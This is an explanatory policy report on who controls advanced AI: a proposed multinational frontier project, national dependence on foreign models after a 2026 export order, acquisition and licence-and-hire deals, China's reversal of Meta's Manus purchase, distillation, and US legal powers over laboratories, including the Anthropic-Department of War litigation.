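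Intelsat reached every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The Europeans had considered building a rival system but lacked the technology, so they accepted a share in Intelsat. The talks went quickly because few countries took part and they agreed only temporary terms. Washington lost influence as a result when the permanent agreement of 1973 capped its votes at 40%. The voting system worked for decades, but Intelsat lost its monopoly, and regional satellites and fibre-optic cables took much of its business. The end of the Cold War also removed Washington's main political reason for supporting it, and the members privatised it in 2001.

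Forethought's 2026 proposal adapts this design to AI. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other founders would together hold 15%. Countries that had agreed not to train frontier models themselves would receive 10%. The remaining 23% would go on sale to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

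A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Releasing a model's weights, deploying a model or changing its basic goals would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The founders' agreement may matter more than the two-thirds vote, because if companies bought all of the 23% and those shares were not counted, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, which is more than two-thirds.

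The plan also has physical safeguards in case the US government tried to seize the project. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. Forethought also proposes that, "if technically feasible", each founder would keep one piece of the encrypted weights, and six founders would have to agree before anyone could combine the pieces. But a data centre normally has to decrypt weights to run a model, so whoever guarded the building might still be able to copy them.

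A greater difficulty is that the members would have to ban frontier training outside the project. When Intelsat began, no private company had a worldwide satellite business to lose. OpenAI and Anthropic already have customers all over the world, and under this plan they could train frontier models only as the project's contractors.

### Thieves inside and rivals outside

Each country that joins a shared project gives spies another way to reach its secrets. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs, for example, was a British citizen working at an American laboratory. Belfield would reduce the risk by having American security services guard the cluster and by relying on countries that already share secret intelligence with the United States. This is sensible, but it would not remove the risk, since Americans also spied for the Soviet Union.

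A member government could also misuse access it had obtained honestly. Belfield suggests two ways of sharing a finished model. Users in every member country could use it through a central service, or a licensed body in each country could receive the weights and run them under supervision. Belfield compares the second to an enrichment plant that supplies low-enriched uranium to power stations. But a power station can't copy its uranium, and turning it into bomb material takes another large plant. Someone with a model's weights can copy them at once and often remove the safeguards cheaply. The central service is therefore much safer against theft, but it leaves members about as dependent on the host country as ordinary customers would be.

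Most of these designs also leave China out. Belfield argues that an allied project would worry Beijing less than a purely American one, because Washington would find it hard to organise a surprise attack without its partners noticing. That may be true, but an alliance of most of China's rivals would still look threatening to Beijing. Forethought would invite China to join as an ordinary member. If China stayed out but stopped training frontier models, it would still receive shares and cheap access. If it refused to stop, members would cut it off from trade in AI. These terms might appeal to a country with no prospect of building such models, but China would be giving up much more because its laboratories are so close to the frontier. The race between states might therefore continue with fewer competitors.

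### What happened when a supplier withdrew access

No joint project exists, and most countries are customers of American or Chinese laboratories. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for advanced AI, according to an index cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). The paper examines the effects of the June 2026 American order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide.

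Businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost access to the models without warning, and usually had no claim for breach of contract. Buying through a large cloud company did not help, since the order applied to Anthropic itself. Two weeks later the Commerce Department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos. On 1 July, 19 days after the order, Fable 5 returned to foreign customers with tighter safeguards. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that another country might switch off overnight.

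One interruption of under three weeks does not prove that access will often fail. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that they are generalising from one case, but argue that governments tend to reuse powers that have worked once. China could also stop its companies publishing their next models.

These customers lack what is usually called "AI sovereignty", which Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, define as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. They propose measuring it by the ratio of the computing power a country controls to the total it uses, with a similar ratio for its frontier models. They draw a comparison with air forces, where a country that buys all its fighter jets abroad depends on the seller, however many it owns.

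The measure shows how much a country depends on foreign computing power, but not how much computing power it has. A country that owns 10 units and rents 90 from abroad scores 10%. If the foreign supplier cuts it off, its score rises to 100%, although it has lost nine-tenths of its capacity. A government should therefore ask what it could still do after a cut-off, and how much it would give up beforehand to be able to do more.

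### Five ways to depend less on a supplier

Governments can combine several of these options. The cost given for the open-weight option is Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate for running either open or licensed models on domestic machines.

| Option | Example | Cost | What the country still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a public model | Singapore's SEA-LION | Part of a S$70 million programme announced in 2023 | Foreign chips and, in some versions, a foreign base model |
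| Buy compute | Britain's plan to expand public AI computing twentyfold by 2030 | £2 billion | Foreign chips |
| Invest in a foreign laboratory | Saudi Arabia's Humain in xAI | $3 billion | The laboratory's managers and the US government |
| Bargain for access | The United Arab Emirates' agreement with Washington | Limits on cooperation with China | American export rules |
| Adopt open-weight models | A national service for government and infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Foreign chips and future releases |

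Public models help most where companies have little reason to invest. Switzerland's Apertus was trained on text in more than a thousand languages. Spain's ALIA project trained its own model for Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician on a Barcelona supercomputer that cost about €150 million and is also used for other scientific research. Singapore's SEA-LION handles South-East Asian languages. Its developers built one 2025 version on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so a national model can still depend on foreign ones.

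According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the Swiss team trained Apertus on about 4,000 chips, while xAI's Colossus 2 data centre has about 550,000. They also point out that matching any fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper, so a determined country can always build a model as capable as last year's. Such a model is good enough for translating official letters or sorting routine security alerts, but it may be too weak against an attacker with this year's model.

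Buying compute makes a country less vulnerable to a sudden cut-off, because a foreign government can't easily switch off a machine it doesn't own or run, though it can refuse to sell a replacement. Isambard-AI, Britain's public AI supercomputer in Bristol, draws about 5 megawatts, while one frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. About 70% of national AI projects involve a foreign partner, usually an American one. Concentrating the machines in a few buildings also creates targets, and Clancy and Naugle mention that Iran has aimed drones at data centres.

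Gulf states have tried to buy a place near the frontier of AI. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024. Saudi Arabia is backing Humain with more than $100 billion in planned spending, mostly on data centres, in addition to its stake in xAI. Funds from Abu Dhabi and Qatar have also bought shares in American laboratories. These shares may pay well, and they protect a country against the chance that most of the profits from AI go abroad. But they give it little control, because American officials screen foreign investments, founders hold most of the votes, and the June order covered every foreign person, including shareholders.

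The Emirates got more from bargaining. Washington agreed to a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus there, and in return they accepted American export conditions and limits on working with China. Woodward and Rogoyski want other countries to seek published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and remedies if access fails. But a later president could ignore such promises. Despite decades of alliance with the United States, Europe spent billions on its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, partly because Washington could deny it GPS in a crisis. A promise is more credible if breaking it would hurt the country that made it. The Netherlands could retaliate by withholding the machines that make advanced chips, but Kenya has nothing comparable and would do better to negotiate as part of a group.

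For most countries, running an open-weight model on their own machines seems the best value. Such a model is usually far more capable than any they could train, and no government can revoke a copy they already have. They need to keep that copy in their own country, because access to a foreign hosting service can be cut off as easily as access to a closed laboratory's model. They also need enough hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3. One such installation would probably cost a few million dollars, and a national service would need many of them.

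Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend hiring staff who can test models, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars a year, and regularly rehearsing the switch from the foreign service to the domestic one. They say none of this should displace basic computer security, since most intrusions still exploit neglected updates and weak passwords. A country that took this advice could have kept its essential services running through the 19-day cut-off of June 2026. But if a cut-off lasted years, its model would fall steadily further behind unless somebody abroad kept publishing new models.

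## How companies and foreign investors acquire AI capability

Companies can acquire AI capability without buying the laboratory that developed it, by hiring its researchers, licensing its code or training their own models on its models' answers. A government can do so by downloading an open-weight model. If much of a laboratory's capability can leave without a change of owner, it is doubtful that whoever owns the laboratory also has its capability, although people who argue about who should own AI often assume this. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI and started a competitor in 2021, and OpenAI received nothing for the know-how they took with them.

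Deals since 2024 provide some evidence, because buyers have put separate prices on companies, staff, technology and computing power.

### Buying the whole company

SpaceX bought two AI companies in 2026. The first was xAI, worth about $250 billion when the merger became final on 6 May, according to Techzine's *SpaceX acquires Cursor for $60 billion*. Elon Musk already controlled both SpaceX and xAI, so the merger mainly gave xAI a parent company with more money. The second acquisition was Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

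In April SpaceX secured the option to either buy Anysphere for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for a partnership. It chose the purchase in June, days after listing its shares, and paid entirely in those shares. According to Geo News' *Musk makes first purchase after becoming trillionaire* (2026), SpaceX agreed to pay $10 billion if the deal collapsed in certain circumstances, or $4 billion if antitrust problems stopped it. Mint's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) confirms that the purchase took effect on 14 August.

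Cursor needed chips to train its own models, and xAI had lost dozens of engineers, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic*. By buying Cursor, SpaceX also gained more than 3,000 customers who each paid at least $100,000 a year. But Cursor had relied mainly on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so SpaceX has to replace those models with its own or keep paying its competitors for them.

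The two companies released their first joint model, Grok 4.5, in July, a month before the purchase took effect, so they did not need common ownership to train a model together. Ownership gave SpaceX a claim on all of Cursor's future profits and ensured that no rival could buy the company. SpaceX apparently thought this was worth another $50 billion, though it paid in shares that had just risen sharply.

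Nvidia agreed in September to pay about $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, which hosts millions of models and datasets and is the main place where developers find open models. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest* reports that roughly $11.9 billion would go to investors and up to about $1 billion in shares to employees who join Nvidia. The shares would encourage staff to stay, because buying a company does not oblige them to. On 4 December the deal was still pending, and Nvidia aimed to complete it in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

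If Nvidia bought Hugging Face, it could influence which models developers see first and how easily they run on rival chips, but it would not have exclusive possession of the models, since other sites can host copies. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the platform would stay open and would not require Nvidia's hardware. *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page on Inside the Suits, a small site that tracks corporate promises, found three of his four promises in a regulatory filing, but found the hardware promise only on his own account. Huang resigned in November, as Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* recounts, so keeping that promise will be up to his successor.

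Buying a company outright also requires a willing seller. OpenAI's nonprofit board turned down Musk's bid. Anthropic's founders have enough votes to decide whether to accept an offer, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records*.

### Hiring the team and licensing the technology

A buyer that wants a start-up's researchers more than its business can hire them and license the technology they were working on. Microsoft set the pattern for these licence-and-hire deals in March 2024. It paid a reported $650 million to Inflection, a start-up with about 70 employees, mostly for a licence to its models and partly for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Two of the three founders and most of the staff joined Microsoft. Inflection kept its models and, under new managers, turned to selling software to businesses.

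Google's deal with Windsurf, another maker of coding tools, shows that a buyer may value a team far more than the company. In July 2025, after OpenAI's plan to buy Windsurf for $3 billion fell through, Google paid about $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence and hired the chief executive and roughly 40 others. Days later a start-up called Cognition bought the rest, including the product, the brand, the customers and some 200 staff, for a reported $250 million. Google had paid nearly ten times as much for a small team and a licence to the code. Windsurf was worth less once its leaders had left, but that also indicates how much of its value depended on them.

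Nvidia has since used this structure for larger deals. In December 2025 it licensed the designs of Groq, a start-up that makes chips for running trained models, and hired its chief executive and other leaders. The National Law Review's *Nvidia-Groq AI Deal* cites reports that put the price at about $17 billion or $20 billion. Investors had last valued the whole company at $7 billion.

In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion to Poolside, which makes AI systems for programming. *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026) reports that the money covers a licence to Poolside's software for building models and the hiring of 109 staff, and that a letter about the deal states it is not an acquisition. That is about $55 million per person hired, though part of the money is for the licence. *Nvidia Reportedly Strikes $7B Licensing And Investment Deal With AI Startup Poolside*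 (Asianet Newsable) reports that Nvidia also invested $1 billion in the remaining company, at a valuation that would give it a stake of about 8%.

A start-up that loses its leaders this way may stay in business. The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia’s licensing deal with Groq* reports that some of these companies have become shells, but Groq still sells cloud computing and said in August that it was raising $350 million, partly from Nvidia.

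### Nearly half of Scale AI

Meta combined a hiring deal with a large shareholding. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which employs people to label and write training data for AI laboratories. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta with a few colleagues to lead its AI research. The shares carried no voting rights, and Scale distributed the money to its existing shareholders.

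Meta got a claim on nearly half of Scale's profits, but those profits depended on customers who competed with Meta. Google and OpenAI soon cut back their work with Scale, which might have learned from that work what they were training their models to do. In July Scale dismissed about 200 employees, or 14% of its staff. Meta probably wanted Wang's leadership more than any other part of the deal, but he provides it under an employment contract and can leave.

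### Suppliers that own part of their customers

Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Anthropic made Amazon's cloud business its main supplier of computing power for training. Anthropic therefore paid some of the investment back to Amazon for computing power.

Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a laboratory, which spends all of it renting the cloud company's computers. If providing that computing costs the cloud company $6 billion, it gets $10 billion of shares for a net outlay of $6 billion and also reports $10 billion in sales. It comes out ahead only if it could not have sold the same computing power to somebody else. If the laboratory fails, the cloud company loses both its investment and a large customer.

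In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. Google, also a large shareholder, rents Anthropic AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom. In late 2025 Broadcom disclosed $21 billion of orders from Anthropic, so it too earns money from computing that Anthropic's investors help finance.

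The US Federal Trade Commission examined three partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers, including Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, and published a staff report in January 2025. The staff found that developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services, and that some investors got confidential technical and business information. They warned that developers might find it hard to switch suppliers, but did not conclude that the deals were illegal.

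Amazon and Google normally have no votes on their Anthropic shares, so their investments have bought them income, orders and some knowledge of the business. A company can also own a lot of computing power without having the best models. Techzine reports that SpaceX was leasing data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google for about $26 billion a year while it was buying Cursor to catch up with Anthropic in coding. Both leases have a 90-day notice period, so Anthropic and Google have secured that capacity for only three months at a time.

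| Deal | Price | What the buyer did not get | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX and Anysphere (Cursor) | $60 billion in shares | The rivals' models that Cursor used | Completed |
| Nvidia and Hugging Face | $12.93 billion | Exclusive possession of the hosted models | Pending |
| Microsoft and Inflection | $650 million | The company | Completed; cleared in Britain |
| Google and Windsurf | $2.4 billion | The product, customers and most staff | Completed; Cognition owns the rest |
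| Nvidia and Groq | $17 billion to $20 billion | The company and its cloud business | Completed; US investigation reported |
| Nvidia and Poolside | $6 billion, plus $1 billion for shares | The company, apart from a small stake | Agreed in August 2026 |
| Meta and Scale AI | $14.3 billion | Votes, and the loyalty of Scale's customers | Completed |

### Why some deals avoid merger review

The US Hart-Scott-Rodino Act usually requires a company to notify the FTC and the Justice Department before buying another company's voting shares or assets for more than a set amount, about $134 million in 2026. The buyer must then wait, normally for 30 days, while the agencies decide whether to investigate. The agencies can ask a court to stop a deal that may substantially reduce competition.

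Mondaq's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* explains that companies do not have to report a non-exclusive licence combined with job offers as an acquisition. Meta's stake in Scale also did not count as voting shares. Antitrust agencies can still investigate such a deal afterwards and challenge it in court, but by then the researchers have changed employers, and a court is very unlikely to order them back.

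The Justice Department opened an investigation into the Groq deal soon after Nvidia announced it. The Indian Express cites two people with knowledge of the case, who said the department might fine Nvidia but would probably not undo the deal, and might find no wrongdoing. The maximum fine for failing to notify regulators was about $53,000 a day in 2025. At that rate, a full year's violation would cost Nvidia about $19 million, roughly a thousandth of what it paid for the deal, so the fine would do little to discourage future deals.

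Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* reports that investigators have also examined whether Nvidia offered larger allocations of its AI chips to customers who bought Groq processors and networking equipment. If proven, this would be more serious than a missing form, because Nvidia would be using its strength in one market to take over another. Nvidia calls the Groq deal an example of a system that rewards entrepreneurs and lets workers pursue their dreams.

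Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said in January 2026 that companies had adopted these structures partly because the Biden administration was hostile to ordinary acquisitions. That may explain the Inflection deal, but Nvidia made both of its large deals after Biden left office, under an administration that approves most mergers. Companies probably find the speed and the lack of a waiting period attractive under any government.

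European authorities have shown that they can treat a deal as a merger even when it isn't structured as one. In September 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team and licensing of its technology amounted to a merger, but cleared it because Inflection was a weak competitor. Germany's authority also considered it a merger but lacked jurisdiction because Inflection had done too little business in Germany. The British authority separately found that it had no power to review Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic.

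The Hugging Face deal is an ordinary purchase, so officials can examine it before it closes. The Justice Department asked whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Officials could make Huang's promises a binding condition of approval, which would protect users better than trusting his successor to keep them. The department had announced no decision by early December.

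### How Washington screens foreign buyers

Foreign buyers face a separate national security review. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, made up of several departments and led by the Treasury, can examine any deal that gives a foreign buyer control of an American business. If the business has critical technology or sensitive personal data, the committee can also examine a small stake that brings a board seat, access to technical secrets or a say in important decisions.

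The committee can impose conditions, and the president can prohibit a deal or order its reversal. The golden share in U.S. Steel came out of one of the committee's reviews. In 2023 Bloomberg reported that the committee had made a Saudi-backed fund sell its shares in Rain AI, a start-up designing AI chips. Stakes with no such rights generally fall outside the committee's powers, which is probably one reason Gulf funds accept so little say in the laboratories they invest in.

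This system deals mainly with investment. If a foreign company just hires American researchers, export controls may stop the researchers from sharing particular technology with it, but not from using their general skills.

### How China reversed Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research by itself. It built the agent largely on other companies' models. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in China in 2022. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) describes how Butterfly Effect turned Manus into a Singapore company in the summer of 2025 and laid off staff in China. Meta bought Manus that December for more than $2 billion.

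Chinese officials began investigating Meta's purchase of Manus soon after it was announced. In April 2026 China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, prohibited foreign investment in Manus, by which time Meta had owned the company for four months. Two of the founders reportedly faced limits on leaving China, according to Realtid's *Efter stoppad Meta-affär*. Meta maintained that the deal "complied fully with applicable law" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026).

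Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026) reports that by June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told its staff to phase the product out, while the founders sought $1 billion towards a buyback. In August Manus said it would delete data that certain users had generated since the purchase. Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG (formerly Sequoia China), all earlier shareholders, bought the company back for $2 billion, and it resumed independent operations under its founders on 1 September, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026).

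AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) reports that Manus raised more than $500 million in October from Boyu Capital, IDG Capital and existing shareholders. Press reports put the company's value at about $4 billion, so Meta roughly recovered its money but missed a doubling in price. The two founders who had reportedly been unable to leave China attended a product launch in Singapore.

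Beijing did this without owning Manus, which had its headquarters outside China. But the founders were Chinese, as were important former investors, and Meta earned about $18 billion in 2024 from advertisers based in China. Any of these ties may have persuaded the companies to comply. Other Chinese founders have probably concluded that moving to Singapore will not put them beyond Beijing's reach.

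Meta had already begun to integrate Manus's team and technology before the deal was reversed, according to UA.News' *Manus raises over $500 million after Meta deal was scrapped*. Even if Meta deleted files and returned shares, its engineers would still remember what they had learned from Manus's team. China recovered the team and its future work, which were probably what it cared about most.

### Theft and training on a rival's answers

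In the best-documented theft from a leading laboratory, Linwei Ding, then a Google engineer, copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. A jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets in January 2026. The theft did not involve model weights. Such files could help a competitor build a training system, but the competitor would still have to buy the chips and train a model.

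Model weights have also leaked. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within about a week anyone could download the weights online. Meta asked websites to remove copies but could not recover them all. Publicly confirmed thefts of a laboratory's best closed model are hard to find, though a laboratory might keep a theft quiet. Laboratories have responded to these risks by restricting which employees can access the weights and monitoring for unusual data transfers.

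Distillation lets a company train its own model on the outputs of a rival's model without obtaining the rival's weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their models on more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in breach of its terms. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee that month. Anthropic's count comes from its own records, which outsiders cannot check, and it does not measure how much the exchanges improved the Chinese models. The laboratories still needed their own chips, engineers and base models.

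The law protects laboratories less against this kind of imitation than against theft. A laboratory can enforce its contract with a customer, but it's unclear whether anyone owns the copyright in a model's answers. Critics point out that the laboratories trained on other people's writing without asking. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over books it had downloaded from pirate sites.

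Laboratories have closed suspicious accounts, and in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. These measures make copying slower and more expensive but cannot stop it completely, because a laboratory has to show customers its model's answers to sell them.

### What a new owner can rely on

The owner of a laboratory controls its buildings, contracts and income, and can usually decide what it releases. But the owner loses exclusive control of the weights if someone copies them, and can lose the know-how if staff leave. These limits apply under all six positions on who should own advanced AI.

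Supporters of competition among private AI companies need merger rules that cover hiring a rival's team as well as buying its shares. Otherwise, a few rich buyers could absorb promising rivals without having to notify regulators. But these supporters should be wary of restricting researchers' freedom to change jobs, since former OpenAI employees used that freedom to found Anthropic.

Employees can still leave a company whose charter blocks unwanted buyers. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Microsoft offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it risked losing nearly all the company's staff. Mission-bound companies therefore need employees who support the mission as well as directors willing to enforce it.

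A public fund could have a similar problem. If one had owned half of Windsurf, Google could still have hired the company's leaders. The fund would have received part of the licence fee if the company had paid it out, but its shares would have lost most of their value. To prevent this, a fund would need a veto over major licences, not just a vote on mergers.

A government's ability to direct AI developers depends less on who holds their shares. The government can apply the same testing and security rules to a model whether its developer is independent or part of SpaceX, and the Manus case shows that it can sometimes reverse a sale. But officials have to act before the knowledge spreads, and they have little power over a foreign laboratory that trains on an American model's answers.

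A national project would have to keep its researchers from leaving for private companies or other countries, and limits on public pay would make that harder. If several countries shared a project, each would also have to stop its companies from hiring away the joint team. The members would need common rules for screening investors, because a buyer rejected by one country could otherwise try to acquire the project's contractors or suppliers in another.

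## Whether a government could take over a laboratory

Staff can leave a company even when it is acquired by agreement, and a seizure would give them more reason to go. A government would also need the legal power to seize a laboratory. American officials have several powers they could use to damage a laboratory or restrict its sales, but it's much less clear that any of these would let them take one over.

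### Orders to produce

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, and renews it every few years. It lets the president require a company to accept a contract needed for national defence and to fill that order before any others. Customers whose orders are delayed as a result cannot sue the company. Anyone who wilfully disobeys can go to prison for up to a year. The president can also allocate scarce materials and services, pay companies to expand production, and demand information from them. In 2023, the Biden administration used the Act in an executive order that made developers of powerful models report their safety tests and large computing clusters, according to The Cairo Review. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

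Most companies that have received orders under the Act make physical goods. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier laboratory, lists aluminium, titanium and medical supplies among the Act's uses. An order for priority access to a laboratory's current model would be fairly similar to an order for such goods, and a court might well enforce it. But Commerce Department rules let a company refuse a priority order if the buyer won't accept the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company doesn't supply the product. A laboratory could argue that its usage policy is one of those regular terms.

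If officials instead wanted a new version of the model that no longer refuses certain tasks, the laboratory could say that no such product exists. jhallard adds that officials would struggle even to specify one, because nobody can predict exactly how retraining will change a model. Forcing a laboratory to change a model's answers might also raise free-speech questions, and no court has ruled on any of these issues.

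The original Act also allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. Under the remaining provisions, the president can direct some of a company's work but cannot transfer its ownership.

### Exclusion, freezes and export controls

Two laws let the Secretary of War keep a supplier out of sensitive military systems. Section 3252 of the military code covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert such a system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" an information technology product. A company excluded under either law can lose a great deal of business, but neither law gives the government any right to the company's models. A department that excludes a laboratory also gives up the laboratory's product, which a takeover is meant to secure.

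The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 allows the president to freeze property in which a foreigner has an interest, and to forbid dealings in it, after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. The owner keeps title to frozen property. The president can confiscate property only in narrow circumstances, such as when its foreign owner has taken part in an attack on the United States. The president could use this law to block a foreign fund's shares in a laboratory, but using it to run an American company would require a very broad reading of it.

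Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, including foreigners inside the United States. They can stop a sale within hours, as they did with Anthropic's Fable 5, but they cannot make a laboratory build anything. They generally do not cover technology that anyone can already download.

A president who used all of these powers against one laboratory might hurt it enough to make its owners sell. If they refused, these powers alone would not be enough to take it from them.

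### The steel mills

In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea and a steel strike hours away, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' managers kept running the mills on the government's behalf. Two laws allowed seizures under certain conditions, but Truman's lawyers admitted that he had not met them and relied instead on his general powers as president and commander-in-chief.

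The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. It held that a president can seize private property only if the Constitution or an act of Congress gives him the power. Truman returned the mills, and the workers went on strike for 53 days.

Later courts have relied most on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He thought a president's power was strongest when Congress had authorised an action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when the president acted against its wishes. In 1947 Congress had rejected a general power to seize plants during labour disputes, so Truman's power was at its weakest. A president who seized an AI laboratory without a new law would face a similar objection, because Congress let the 1950 requisition power lapse. Government lawyers could reply that Congress was thinking about factories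 at the time, not AI.

The other seizure law from Truman's time, passed in 1948, is still in force. It lets the president place compulsory orders for goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. If the owner of a plant refuses to fill such an order, the president can take possession of the plant, operate it to produce the goods and pay fair compensation. It is unsettled whether model weights count as "articles or materials", or a laboratory as a "plant". Even if they do, the government would possess the laboratory only to fill an order and would not own it.

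Congress could settle the question by passing a law. According to The Cairo Review, a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The Cairo Review interprets this as an early sign of contingency planning rather than an immediate plan.

### The railways

Congress authorised the takeover of the railways in the First World War through a 1916 law that let the president take possession of transport systems in wartime. Woodrow Wilson used it in December 1917, when freight was piling up on the way to the eastern ports. The owners kept their shares, and Congress set their rent at each railway's average operating income over the three years to June 1917, or about $900 million a year in total. It also promised to return the lines within 21 months of peace.

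A new federal agency pooled wagons and terminals, raised wages and left most managers in place. The owners got their railways back in March 1920. By then the takeover had cost taxpayers more than $1 billion.

A laboratory would be harder to take over in this way than a railway. Nobody could move the track abroad, and train drivers who disliked working for the government had no large private railway to join. A reasonable rent was also fairly easy to calculate because the business was mature. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*, so three-year averages would badly understate what its owners stood to lose.

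### Anthropic and the Department of War

The closest recent test of the government's power over a laboratory began as a dispute over contract terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and that in autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove its usage limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

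Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons on its own, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing laws. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

The department already had the model on its own systems, where Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, alter the model or switch it off. The two limits existed only in the contract, so the department wanted permission for uses that Anthropic had no technical means of preventing.

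On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Amodei three days to agree to supply it without the limits. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since Claude could hardly be both too dangerous to buy and too important to do without.

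Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and gave agencies that depended on them up to six months to do so. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a risk under both supply-chain laws, but he did not carry out the threat to use the Defense Production Act. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received Hegseth's letter, the under-secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei to say that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

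### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because challenges under the 2018 Act go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit). Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled in its favour on 26 March (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*) and blocked the measures before her while the case went on. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act. Its judges weighed a contained financial risk to one company against court interference in military supply during a war (the passage is quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

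Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Section 3252 was meant for saboteurs and did not let Hegseth order a general boycott. The department had first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but later argued that the real danger was a corrupted update. Lin took this change as a sign that its reasons were invented.

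Anthropic lost one claim, in which it cited *Youngstown* to argue that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using Claude. Lin ruled that the company had not shown this. Deciding what agencies may buy is much closer to a president's ordinary work than running steel mills, the power at issue in *Youngstown*.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the case depended largely on the word "manipulate". The majority held that training Claude to refuse some tasks manipulates the product, whatever Anthropic's motive. It also accepted that a defence system relying on Claude might fail to respond when needed. In its view, the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

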